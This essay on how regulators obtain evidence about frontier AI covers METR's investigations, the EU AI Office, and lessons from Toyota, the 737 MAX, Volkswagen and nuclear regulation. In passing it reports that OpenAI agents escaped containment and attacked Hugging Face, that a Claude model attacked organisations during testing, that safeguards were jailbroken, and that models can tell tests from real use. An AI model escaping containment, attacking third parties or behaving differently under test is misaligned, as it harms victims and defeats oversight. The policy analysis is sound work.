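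American lawmakers depended on the same sources. On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and to say whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the incident (METR, *Updates*).

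### What the European Commission had to request

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect about three weeks after the attack. By September the Commission was warning both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed that its own Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as saying on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them.

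The Commission needed facts before it could use such powers, so in October it demanded information from both companies, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had hit any organisations based in the EU, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

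METR's published report could not have covered much of this. Its agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how extensive the security breach was, whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate, and whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. The agreed questions made sense for researchers who wanted to understand how agents behave. But the AI Office has to decide whether a company met its duties to reduce risk and whether Europeans suffered harm, and it had to go back to the companies for most of the evidence.

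By 6 December it had their replies and was still assessing them. Stanciuc relays Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. Lawyers also disagree about how far the AI Act applies to incidents during testing, and better evidence will not settle the disagreement.

The requests gave the Commission more control over the questions than METR had, but the companies still compiled the answers. If a company replies that no EU organisation was affected, someone at the AI Office has to judge whether the company's search would have found one. METR's experience with the transcripts suggests that the AI Office should ask for the search terms as well as the results.

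### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study did not concern an attack, so no victim had logs to compare with the company's account. A regulator might care about the speedup because safeguards that take a year to build could arrive too late if models improve twice as much in that year.

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but did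 not have unrestricted access to the models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. At those rates, one year would bring as much progress as about 16 months or three years at the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain.

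The public part of the argument rests mostly on AECI, Anthropic's own index of general capability. AECI scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The lower figure may mean that Anthropic's index understated the capability of its earlier models. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case a comparison across companies would hide some of its progress. The public doesn't know how Anthropic trains its models, so it can't choose between these explanations.

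METR had more evidence than this, but the published version omits most of what it found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but cannot check the reasoning that relies on it.

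Anthropic's reason is serious, because details of how a leading company speeds up its research would help its rivals and could hasten the acceleration that METR was worried about. But this argument against publishing the evidence is much weaker against showing it to a regulator that must keep it confidential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

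The same investigation let METR compare the public and private versions of a document that a regulator might otherwise have accepted without checking. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but one of less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

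The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny beside the uncertainty in every estimate, and METR's view that the public report understated the acceleration does not depend on it. The public report took an uncertain judgement close to a line and stated which side the company was on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold already. A regulator with only the public report would have had little reason to ask whether they had.

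### The four answers for each piece of evidence

| Evidence | Who ran the test? | Who chose it? | Who saw the raw data? | Who could repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI ran the agents. METR and Redwood analysed the records. | OpenAI set the dates and selected the transcripts. OpenAI and the investigators agreed the questions. | OpenAI, and the three investigators for the records it supplied | Only OpenAI could run the main model again. Others could reanalyse the records if they obtained them. |
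| Replies to the Commission | OpenAI and Anthropic each searched their own records. | The Commission chose the questions. | The companies, as far as is publicly known | The Commission, if it gets the underlying records and has people to analyse them |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic. METR saw the private report and much other internal data. | METR recalculated one figure. Readers of the public version could not. |
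| Assessment of Anthropic's acceleration | Anthropic supplied the scores. METR analysed them. | Anthropic built the main index. METR chose how to analyse it. | Anthropic, and METR in part | Anyone can repeat the part that uses released models. The rest needs internal data. |

In every row, a company supplied the underlying records and, as far as is publicly known, no regulator had seen the raw data. The Commission's answers could change once it finishes with the replies, for example if it asks for transcripts or runs its own tests under the powers in Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act.

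### The case for voluntary disclosure

People content with this arrangement can point out that it worked. OpenAI named its own models as the attackers, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. METR published four weeks after agreeing on the terms, whereas the Commission, despite its legal powers, was still reading replies in December. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they complained that their data were incomplete. Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access and let it publish a finding that contradicted the company's own public report.

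A compulsory investigation might have produced less evidence, because employees who talk freely to visiting researchers may speak only through lawyers to an investigator who can fine their company. Outside review has also expanded to some subjects that METR's first investigation left out. In October, METR and Redwood reported that they had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

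The argument is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, so OpenAI was partly choosing whether to disclose its role before someone else did. OpenAI had also seen warning signs weeks before the breach (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). METR notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. OpenAI described the agents' use of these boards at a security conference after the attack, and METR's agreed scope did not let it investigate them.

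Voluntary access also affects what outsiders write. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that relies on being invited back has reason to be tactful even when nobody pays it. A regulator with a legal right of entry has less reason to be tactful, but it may also find fewer people willing to explain what the records mean.

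### What a regulator could have established alone

A regulator with good security investigators and Hugging Face's cooperation could have established that an automated attack took place, how long it lasted and which of the company's systems it touched. It could not have reconstructed the agents' reasoning or learned that many of their tasks were impossible. It would also have struggled to find other victims that had not noticed an intrusion.

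A regulator could have looked for Anthropic's acceleration by testing released models and plotting their scores over time. Mowshowitz points out that someone using only public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. Data from the unreleased models made the acceleration much harder to dismiss. Experts without the internal data also guessed low. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

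In either case, more researchers would have helped a regulator only if they had access to the companies' records. With that access, the work did not take much staff time. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, so an assessment of that size would take less than 2 per cent of the unit's year. This assumes the unit has people with METR's skills who are available. The Hugging Face investigation took fewer days but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services, which OpenAI provided free. A regulator would have to pay for similar services or accept them from the company under investigation.

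No such regulator examined either case, so it is unknown whether one would have found more than METR did. The AI Office had no enforcement powers when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its late start is weak evidence about the quality of its staff. Both companies chose to cooperate with METR. An incident that a company successfully hid would not appear in the record, and government inspectors may be valuable mainly in such cases.

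Governments could test at modest cost whether they need to duplicate outside evaluators' work. The next time a developer gives an outside evaluator its records, a public team could receive the same records and write its own report before seeing the evaluator's. The case for duplicating the work inside government would be weaker if the two teams agreed, and stronger if the public team found something that mattered to enforcement and that the evaluator had missed. Governments would need to choose team members who had not learned their methods from the evaluator, which would take some care because METR already provides technical assistance to the AI Office and works in partnership with AISI.

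## Learning from cars, aircraft and nuclear power

AI regulation is too young to show whether regulators with their own researchers find more than those without, but older industries have a longer record. American regulators of cars, aircraft and nuclear reactors have all needed facts about products that the makers understood better than they did, and official inquiries have examined how the regulators got those facts or failed to.

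### Toyota and the NASA engineers

In early 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, needed to know whether faulty electronics were making Toyota cars speed up on their own. In older cars a mechanical linkage ran from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Toyota had replaced the linkage with sensors, wiring and software, in the Camry's case from the 2002 model onward.

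NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) lists eight investigations by the agency since 2000 into unintended acceleration in Toyotas. Two of them, into pedals that a floor mat or a loose trim panel could trap, led to recalls. In 2004 the agency investigated the electronic throttle itself and closed the case after four months because it had found no physical evidence of a fault. It had learned how the system worked largely from Toyota's engineers.

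In August 2009 four people died near San Diego after a floor mat made for another model trapped the accelerator pedal of their Lexus, a Toyota brand. By January 2010 Toyota had recalled more than seven million vehicles for trapped or sticking pedals. Some witnesses at congressional hearings blamed the electronics instead, and some questioned whether NHTSA had the expertise to find an electronic defect. Drivers' complaints could not settle the matter because publicity prompted many of them. Of the Toyota complaints that NHTSA analysed, 71 per cent arrived after the October 2009 recall.

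NHTSA asked NASA for help because NASA neither makes nor regulates cars but has long experience finding faults in electronics and software. According to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011), the team had unrestricted access to the throttle's design, its software and Toyota's design engineers. The team looked for failures that could open the throttle wide without leaving a trouble code, the record a car's computer stores when it detects a fault, and identified two candidates.

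One was a software error in the main processor that the monitoring system failed to notice. The engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a way such an error could occur and found none. The other was a pair of electrical faults in the pedal's sensors that together would look like a driver pressing the pedal. This was at least physically possible, because the team found a tin whisker, a hair-like metal crystal, in a pedal from a complainant's car. It had caused a partial short circuit of the kind that could be the first of the two faults.

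NASA used repair records to judge whether the pair of faults was happening on the road. Faults would escape detection only if they fell within a narrow range of electrical resistance and arose in the right sequence. Most faults would fall outside that range and leave a trouble code, so if undetected pairs were causing accidents, garages should have seen many more pedals with recorded faults. Toyota's warranty data showed no such pattern. The team also exposed six cars, which NHTSA had acquired from owners who had complained, to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none raced.

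In February 2011, after ten months' work, NASA reported that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had described, but added that its failure to find proof "does not mean it could not occur". In the announcement, the transport secretary, Ray LaHood, was less careful, saying "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019). Toyota eventually recalled nearly eight million vehicles for the two mechanical defects and paid $48.8 million in penalties over the timing of its recalls.

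Michael Barr, a software expert who also examined the source code, disagreed with NASA. Plaintiffs had hired him for a lawsuit over a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry, the model year NASA had studied most closely, and he testified that the code contained defects that could open the throttle. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. A verdict is weaker evidence about software than a long engineering study, but the disagreement is a reason to read NASA's caveat literally.

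In *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a National Research Council committee judged that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation. The committee still found it "troubling" that people had raised questions about electronics that NHTSA "could not answer convincingly" without extensive help, especially since electronic throttles were simple compared with the systems carmakers were developing. NHTSA had reached a defensible conclusion in 2004 but lacked the expertise to convince others.

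The committee called it unrealistic to expect NHTSA to employ specialists in every relevant field, and recommended a standing panel of outside experts. It also declined to urge the agency to hire more engineers or build new laboratories before it had worked out what they would do. Most of the review supports relying on outside expertise, but the agency still needed enough skill of its own to detect defects in complex electronics, assess proposed remedies with confidence, and recognise when to call in outsiders.

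### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether a new version of Boeing's 737 was safe to fly. US law lets the FAA delegate parts of this work to qualified private parties. Under its delegation programme, selected Boeing employees checked Boeing's designs against the rules and approved them on the FAA's behalf, while an FAA office supervised them and did the work the agency had not delegated. That office had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation's report on a review by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

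The FAA most needed to understand flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. MCAS had activated on both flights, and 346 people died.

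Afterwards the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS". Boeing had given fragments of information about it to groups in the certification process that were not in contact with one another, and had not updated some of the certification documents when the design changed. The draft manual for pilots no longer described MCAS, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully know about the system. The reviewers believed that if the agency's technical staff had understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

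The certification also relied on Boeing's assumption that a pilot would respond correctly to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot should be able to overcome. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which allows one second to recognise a failure and three to react. The three-second figure goes back to at least 1968, and the reviewers could find no study that supported it. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times. Several of the FAA's own studies had found that private pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, but the agency had not changed its guidance.

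Investigators disagreed about how much to blame delegation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month inquiry, described "grossly insufficient oversight" and attributed it to regulatory capture. The international reviewers noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and thought even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. At the FAA, though, too few specialists had worked on the project, some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the aircraft, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the agency. More staff would have eased the shortage of specialists but done less about the scattered information, unless one of them had been responsible for following MCAS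 through the whole process.

A company can influence even the tests its regulator runs. While the FAA was deciding whether to let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again, it ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

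The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's Air Resources Board each had a laboratory where they could test cars themselves. The EPA's laboratory, in Ann Arbor, Michigan, was separate from the research office that the agency moved to close in 2025. Both regulators wanted to know how much nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that harms the lungs, diesel cars produced. In the official test, a car ran on rollers and followed a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. The company had sold such cars in the US since the 2009 model year, and the official tests had not exposed them.

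In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired a small team at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on the road, on a budget well under $100,000. Nobody involved was looking for fraud. The group expected American diesels to be clean, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The team fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on ordinary roads, mainly in California. Gregory Thompson, Daniel Carder and colleagues reported the results in May 2014:

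| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit |

The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so the Jetta was emitting roughly 1 to 2.5 grams. Both Volkswagens had met the limit on the rollers in California's laboratory. The BMW, also a diesel, had kept its emissions down on similar roads, so it was hard to blame the equipment or the driving conditions.

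The measurements revealed a problem but not its cause. Volkswagen told the regulators that the problem was technical, and in December 2014 it began recalling about half a million cars for a software update. California's engineers then tested updated cars and found that they still polluted far too much on the road. The EPA and California refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained why, and in September 2015 it admitted that it had installed software to defeat the test. The EPA put emissions at up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

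The university team could not have forced that admission, because it had no power to keep a car off the market. The regulators had that power and their own laboratories, but for years they relied on a test whose conditions any manufacturer could look up. After the discovery, they also needed their laboratories to check whether the recall had worked.

Europe had an earlier chance to act in 2011, when scientists at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, published road measurements showing that diesel cars emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The results showed that the official test was a poor guide to actual driving, though they did not prove that any company was cheating. The EU did not start requiring road tests for new models until September 2017.

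### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research office

Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the US. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split it up and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with its own Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. The office's director recommends the research that the commission needs for licensing, and carries it out or contracts for it. The office leaves the design of better reactors to others, and much of its work is confirmatory research, which checks the safety analyses that companies submit.

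One such programme concerned what would happen if a large pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water. Companies used computer calculations to show that emergency cooling would keep the fuel from overheating, but nobody could test this by breaking a pipe in a commercial reactor. In small experiments in Idaho around 1970, much of the emergency water failed to reach a mock reactor core. After long hearings, the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a rule that limited the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 1,204 °C (2,200 °F). Because the science was uncertain, the rule also required companies to use pessimistic assumptions in their calculations.

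The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the Loss-of-Fluid Test, a project to test those calculations. It used a reactor in Idaho that produced 50 megawatts of heat, compared with more than 3,000 in a large commercial plant. Researchers simulated pipe breaks and recorded the temperature of the fuel tubes. In the first large-break test with the reactor producing power, in December 1978, the tubes peaked at around 520 °C. In a harsher test in 1982, they reached about 800 °C. Researchers working for the commission also wrote their own computer programs and checked them against the experiments. They could then use these programs to check a company's figures without relying on the company's program.

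In 1988 the commission changed the rule to let companies use realistic calculations instead of the pessimistic ones, provided they also worked out how uncertain the results were. Regulation and research were fully joined in this case. The regulator wrote a cautious rule while the science was unsettled, paid for the experiments that would settle it, and relaxed the rule when the results came in. Companies gained too, which counts against any objection from them that a regulator with researchers will only add requirements.

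The arrangement took well over a decade, and it did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The accident began with a minor fault, then a valve stuck open and cooling water slowly escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The commission's experiments had concentrated on large pipe breaks, even though a major risk study it published in 1975 indicated that small leaks were the greater danger. After the accident, the researchers in Idaho turned to small leaks.

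Contractors and national laboratories do much of the experimental work for the commission's in-house research office. The commission's staff choose the questions, and they can see the raw data and decide what the results mean for a licence.

### What carries over to AI

In-house researchers are neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to get the right answer. NHTSA borrowed engineers from NASA and got an answer that the National Academies accepted. The EPA had a good laboratory of its own, but Volkswagen fooled it until people with no role in approving cars took a measurement the company had not prepared for. These cases support using several independent sources of evidence, so that a manufacturer cannot defeat them all in the same way. They also support having some in-house staff, because an official had to recognise that NHTSA needed NASA's help, and California's engineers had to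 show that Volkswagen's recall had failed.

These cases support even more strongly the claim that research has to be able to change the rules. The FAA had studies of slow pilot reactions, the European Commission had road measurements of diesels, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a study pointing to small leaks. The public had already paid for this knowledge in each case, but the people who set the test or the research priorities had not acted on it. Hiring more researchers would not by itself have solved that problem.

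Four famous cases can't show how often any arrangement works. Disasters and scandals lead to official inquiries, but a regulator's engineer who spots a flaw before approval usually leaves no written account. The historical record therefore probably understates what in-house staff achieve, and it may also omit mistakes by borrowed experts that nobody noticed.

The most obvious difference between AI and these industries is how fast AI changes. NASA could spend ten months studying a throttle system that Toyota had introduced years earlier, because millions of the cars were still on the road. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, a regulator that began a ten-month study when a model came out would probably finish after the developer had moved on to a successor. It would therefore need agreements with outside experts in place before an incident, or staff who could start at once.

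AI also has fewer agreed tests. The university team could compare its measurements with a legal limit in grams per mile, and the Idaho researchers could compare theirs with a temperature limit. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that even drug-style approval, which some people propose for AI, relies on regulators knowing most of the harms to look for and being able to measure how often they occur. They argue that neither frontier models nor their harms are so well defined. An AI regulator therefore has to help develop the measurements while using them, which is an argument for employing or funding people who can.

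Volkswagen's trick has a close parallel in AI, since models can increasingly tell tests from real use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, so some people knew the truth and could eventually be made to admit it. A model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending or knowing it, and pressing the developer for an explanation would then achieve little. Regulators would need to vary their test conditions and compare the results with records of how the model behaves in use. The university team could do the equivalent by driving a car out of the laboratory. Outsiders can do something similar with a released model, but they need the company's permission or a legal power to test one it hasn't released.

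AI expertise is also concentrated in a few companies. NHTSA could borrow experts from NASA because NASA had developed the skills NHTSA needed by building spacecraft. No public agency has comparable experience of training frontier models. A regulator can ask outside evaluators such as METR, university researchers or a government body such as AISI for help, but these groups are small, and many of the people who know most about a frontier model work for its developer or a competitor. That makes it riskier to plan on borrowing experts in an emergency, and harder to hire them in advance because the regulator has to compete with those companies for staff.

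## Choosing where the researchers sit

A regulator that cannot count on borrowing AI experts in an emergency needs some of them in permanent posts, though not necessarily at the regulator itself. Their employer affects what happens to their findings. Suppose a researcher discovers, two weeks before a model's release, that users can easily bypass the filter meant to stop the model from helping with chemical weapons. Some employers could order the company to fix the filter, while others could only tell the company about the problem.

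One way to compare institutions is to follow this finding through each one and ask who decided to test the filter, who tested it, who received the result, and who could act on it.

### Inside the enforcer

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, employs evaluators in a safety unit. The office chooses what to test, guided by the duties in the Act, and its staff or appointed experts run the tests. The results go to colleagues who prepare decisions for the Commission, which can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release, so the order about the filter might come after the launch. Even so, a finding can lead to a binding order much more directly than at AISI or CAISSI. The researchers also work beside the lawyers who will have to defend their evidence, so they soon learn what a company is likely to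 challenge.

However, urgent cases can take time away from research. A unit of 36 people that has to read OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about their escaped agents, for example, has less time to develop next year's tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission protects its research from casework by giving it a separate office. Companies are also likely to be more guarded with people who can fine them. And a researcher who finds that a required test is worthless has to tell the colleagues who have been enforcing it.

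### Beside the government, without powers

AISI is part of a British ministry, not a regulator. It chooses its research questions within the government's priorities, and developers decide which unreleased models to show it. AISI's staff run the tests and report to the developer and policymakers. Only the developer could delay the release to fix the filter. Ministers could press the company in private or propose a law, but a law would take far longer than two weeks.

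A company risks less by showing an unfinished model to researchers who can't punish it, so AISI's lack of power probably helps it get access. AISI can also spend a year on a difficult question without having to build a legal case. The arrangement fails when a developer disputes a finding or decides that a fix would take too long, because nobody has a duty to respond.

Some British researchers want a regulator as well. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a "flexible, principles-based regulator" to oversee the most advanced AI development. It describes how the UK told its existing regulators to govern AI lightly, at the point of use, and left the development of frontier models unregulated even after it set up AISI. The government elected in 2024 promised to close that gap but had not done so when the paper was written.

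Under principles-based regulation, the law states broad aims and officials judge whether a company's methods meet them. This suits a field whose tests are still unsettled, because officials can expect better methods each year without asking Parliament for a new law. But, like the AI Act's state-of-the-art duty, it leaves technical judgements to the regulator's staff instead of settling them in the statute.

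Such a regulator would need either AISI's researchers or some of its own. If it absorbed AISI, findings would reach the people with the power to act on them more directly, but developers might become less open. If AISI stayed separate, it could keep its working relationships with developers, and the law could require the regulator to respond to AISI's findings within a set time. The regulator would still need a few people who understood AISI's work well enough to defend decisions based on it.

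### A unit that measures

CAISI belongs to NIST, an agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards for many industries. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), a commentary written when the unit was still the US AI Safety Institute, explains how such an agency can influence companies it cannot compel. Since 2017, NIST has tested facial-recognition programs that developers submit voluntarily, and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races. Buyers can use the rankings to choose a product, which gives developers a commercial reason to improve. The commentary calls for a permanent unit to do the same for frontier models.

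To test a frontier model, the unit first agrees on access with the developer. The unit's staff or a partner such as Scale then run the tests. The developer and the government receive the results, and customers can act on them too if the unit publishes them. Because the unit is neutral and cannot impose fines, it can also bring competitors together to agree on methods. More than 280 organisations joined the consortium it announced in February 2024.

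The institute's early evaluations gave customers little information before a release. In November 2024 the institute reported that its researchers had got past the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet using publicly available methods. By then the model had been on sale for about four weeks. The institute published its evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, 13 days after the full model came out. The companies may have seen the results earlier.

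Rankings also work best when a bad product hurts the buyer. An airport that buys inaccurate face scanners will have queues at its gates. But a business that buys a chatbot loses nothing when a stranger uses the same chatbot to plan a chemical attack, so it has little reason to pay more for a better filter. Customers also need to see the results before they can act on them, and in November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the unit had stopped publishing its research.

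### A national laboratory

In 2023, the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) proposed something much larger, a laboratory called Sentinel that it hoped would become the "brain" of a British and an international regulator. Sentinel's scientists would choose the questions and do the research, using code and other details that companies provided voluntarily or because the law required it. They would advise the UK and partner countries, and regulators would act on the advice.

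Sentinel's scientists would develop tests and decide which to keep secret, so developers could not train models to pass them. They would also work on ways to contain dangerous systems and assess whether superintelligent abilities were likely to arrive within two years. Sentinel would support new kinds of AI that people could more easily interpret and control, because TBI worried that companies were focusing too much on language models.

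TBI set four conditions that it called red lines, and warned that Sentinel would probably fail if the government crossed them:

- It needs enough money to work at the cutting edge, and the freedom to form partnerships with companies quickly.
- It needs the same freedom of action as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British body that funds high-risk research, and the ability to recruit top technical staff.
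- A technical expert, such as the head of a leading company's laboratory, should run it without bureaucratic interference.
- It needs strong security, to keep dangerous models from leaking to hostile actors and to contain dangerous systems.

TBI used DeepMind, the London AI company, as a reference point for funding. It estimated that DeepMind's budget was about £1 billion a year before the company merged with another part of Google. Most of that would have gone on salaries and computing power. TBI thought it better not to fund a laboratory at all than to give it too little to matter globally.

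The £1 billion figure is a poor guide to the cost of testing, because DeepMind was building advanced AI, whereas TBI wanted Sentinel to understand the frontier without advancing it. METR's small team learned something important at Anthropic, largely from the company's own records, which counts against the claim that only a very large laboratory is worth having. But a government that wanted to invent new kinds of AI would need far more money and computing power.

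Some of the conditions are hard to meet together. A director from a leading company would know the technology, but might own shares in that company or hope to return to it. TBI also wanted Sentinel to welcome scientists from allied countries, which would make its secrets harder to keep.

The design is least clear about who would act on a finding. TBI described Sentinel as an adviser to regulators, but also wanted it to form the international regulatory function within five years. Until a regulator is required to consider its advice, a national laboratory that finds a broken filter is in the same position as AISI, but costs much more.

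### Panels and contracts

A government can also buy or borrow evidence from people it does not employ, and the EU does both. If its scientific panel of independent experts suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" explaining the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company on the panel's behalf.

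The panel costs little and lets outsiders raise a problem that the office has missed or would rather not pursue. But its members have other jobs, and the panel has no laboratory. In the filter example, they would probably know nothing until the model came out, unless someone at the company told them. The Commission also does not have to act on an alert.

Under an evaluation contract, the office sets the question, and a contractor does the work and returns the result. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, divided among subjects that included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A contract can bring in specialists much faster than a public body could train them, and the office doesn't have to keep them once the work ends.

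Contracts fail when the buyer can't tell good work from bad. If the office doesn't specify how hard the contractor should try to break the filter, a weak attempt will satisfy the contract. A contractor may also want work from the developers it is testing. The office therefore needs people who can write a demanding specification, check the result and recognise a conflict of interest.

### Licensed verifiers and regulatory markets

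Private organisations could also take over most of the regulator's job. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed such a system, called a regulatory market, in 2023. The government would license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to choose one but could switch. The regulators would compete on the cost and efficiency of their services. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the system would cover.

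Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, adapted the idea to frontier AI. Under the scheme in Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, joining would be voluntary:

1. A legislature creates a government commission, which licenses private verifiers with technical skill and independence from industry.
2. A developer chooses a verifier, which sets safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
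3. A certified developer gains protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. The protection does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct by the developer.
4. The verifier can withdraw a certificate, and the commission can withdraw a negligent verifier's licence.

If the commission revokes a verifier's licence, every developer that used that verifier loses its protection. Ball included this penalty to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient verifier, since one client's disaster could expose all the others to lawsuits.

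In the filter example, the verifier would choose the test, run it and give the developer the result. If the developer refused to fix the filter, the verifier could withdraw its certificate, but the developer could still release the model and accept the risk of being sued. That risk may deter a company with valuable assets but have little effect on one that is running out of money.

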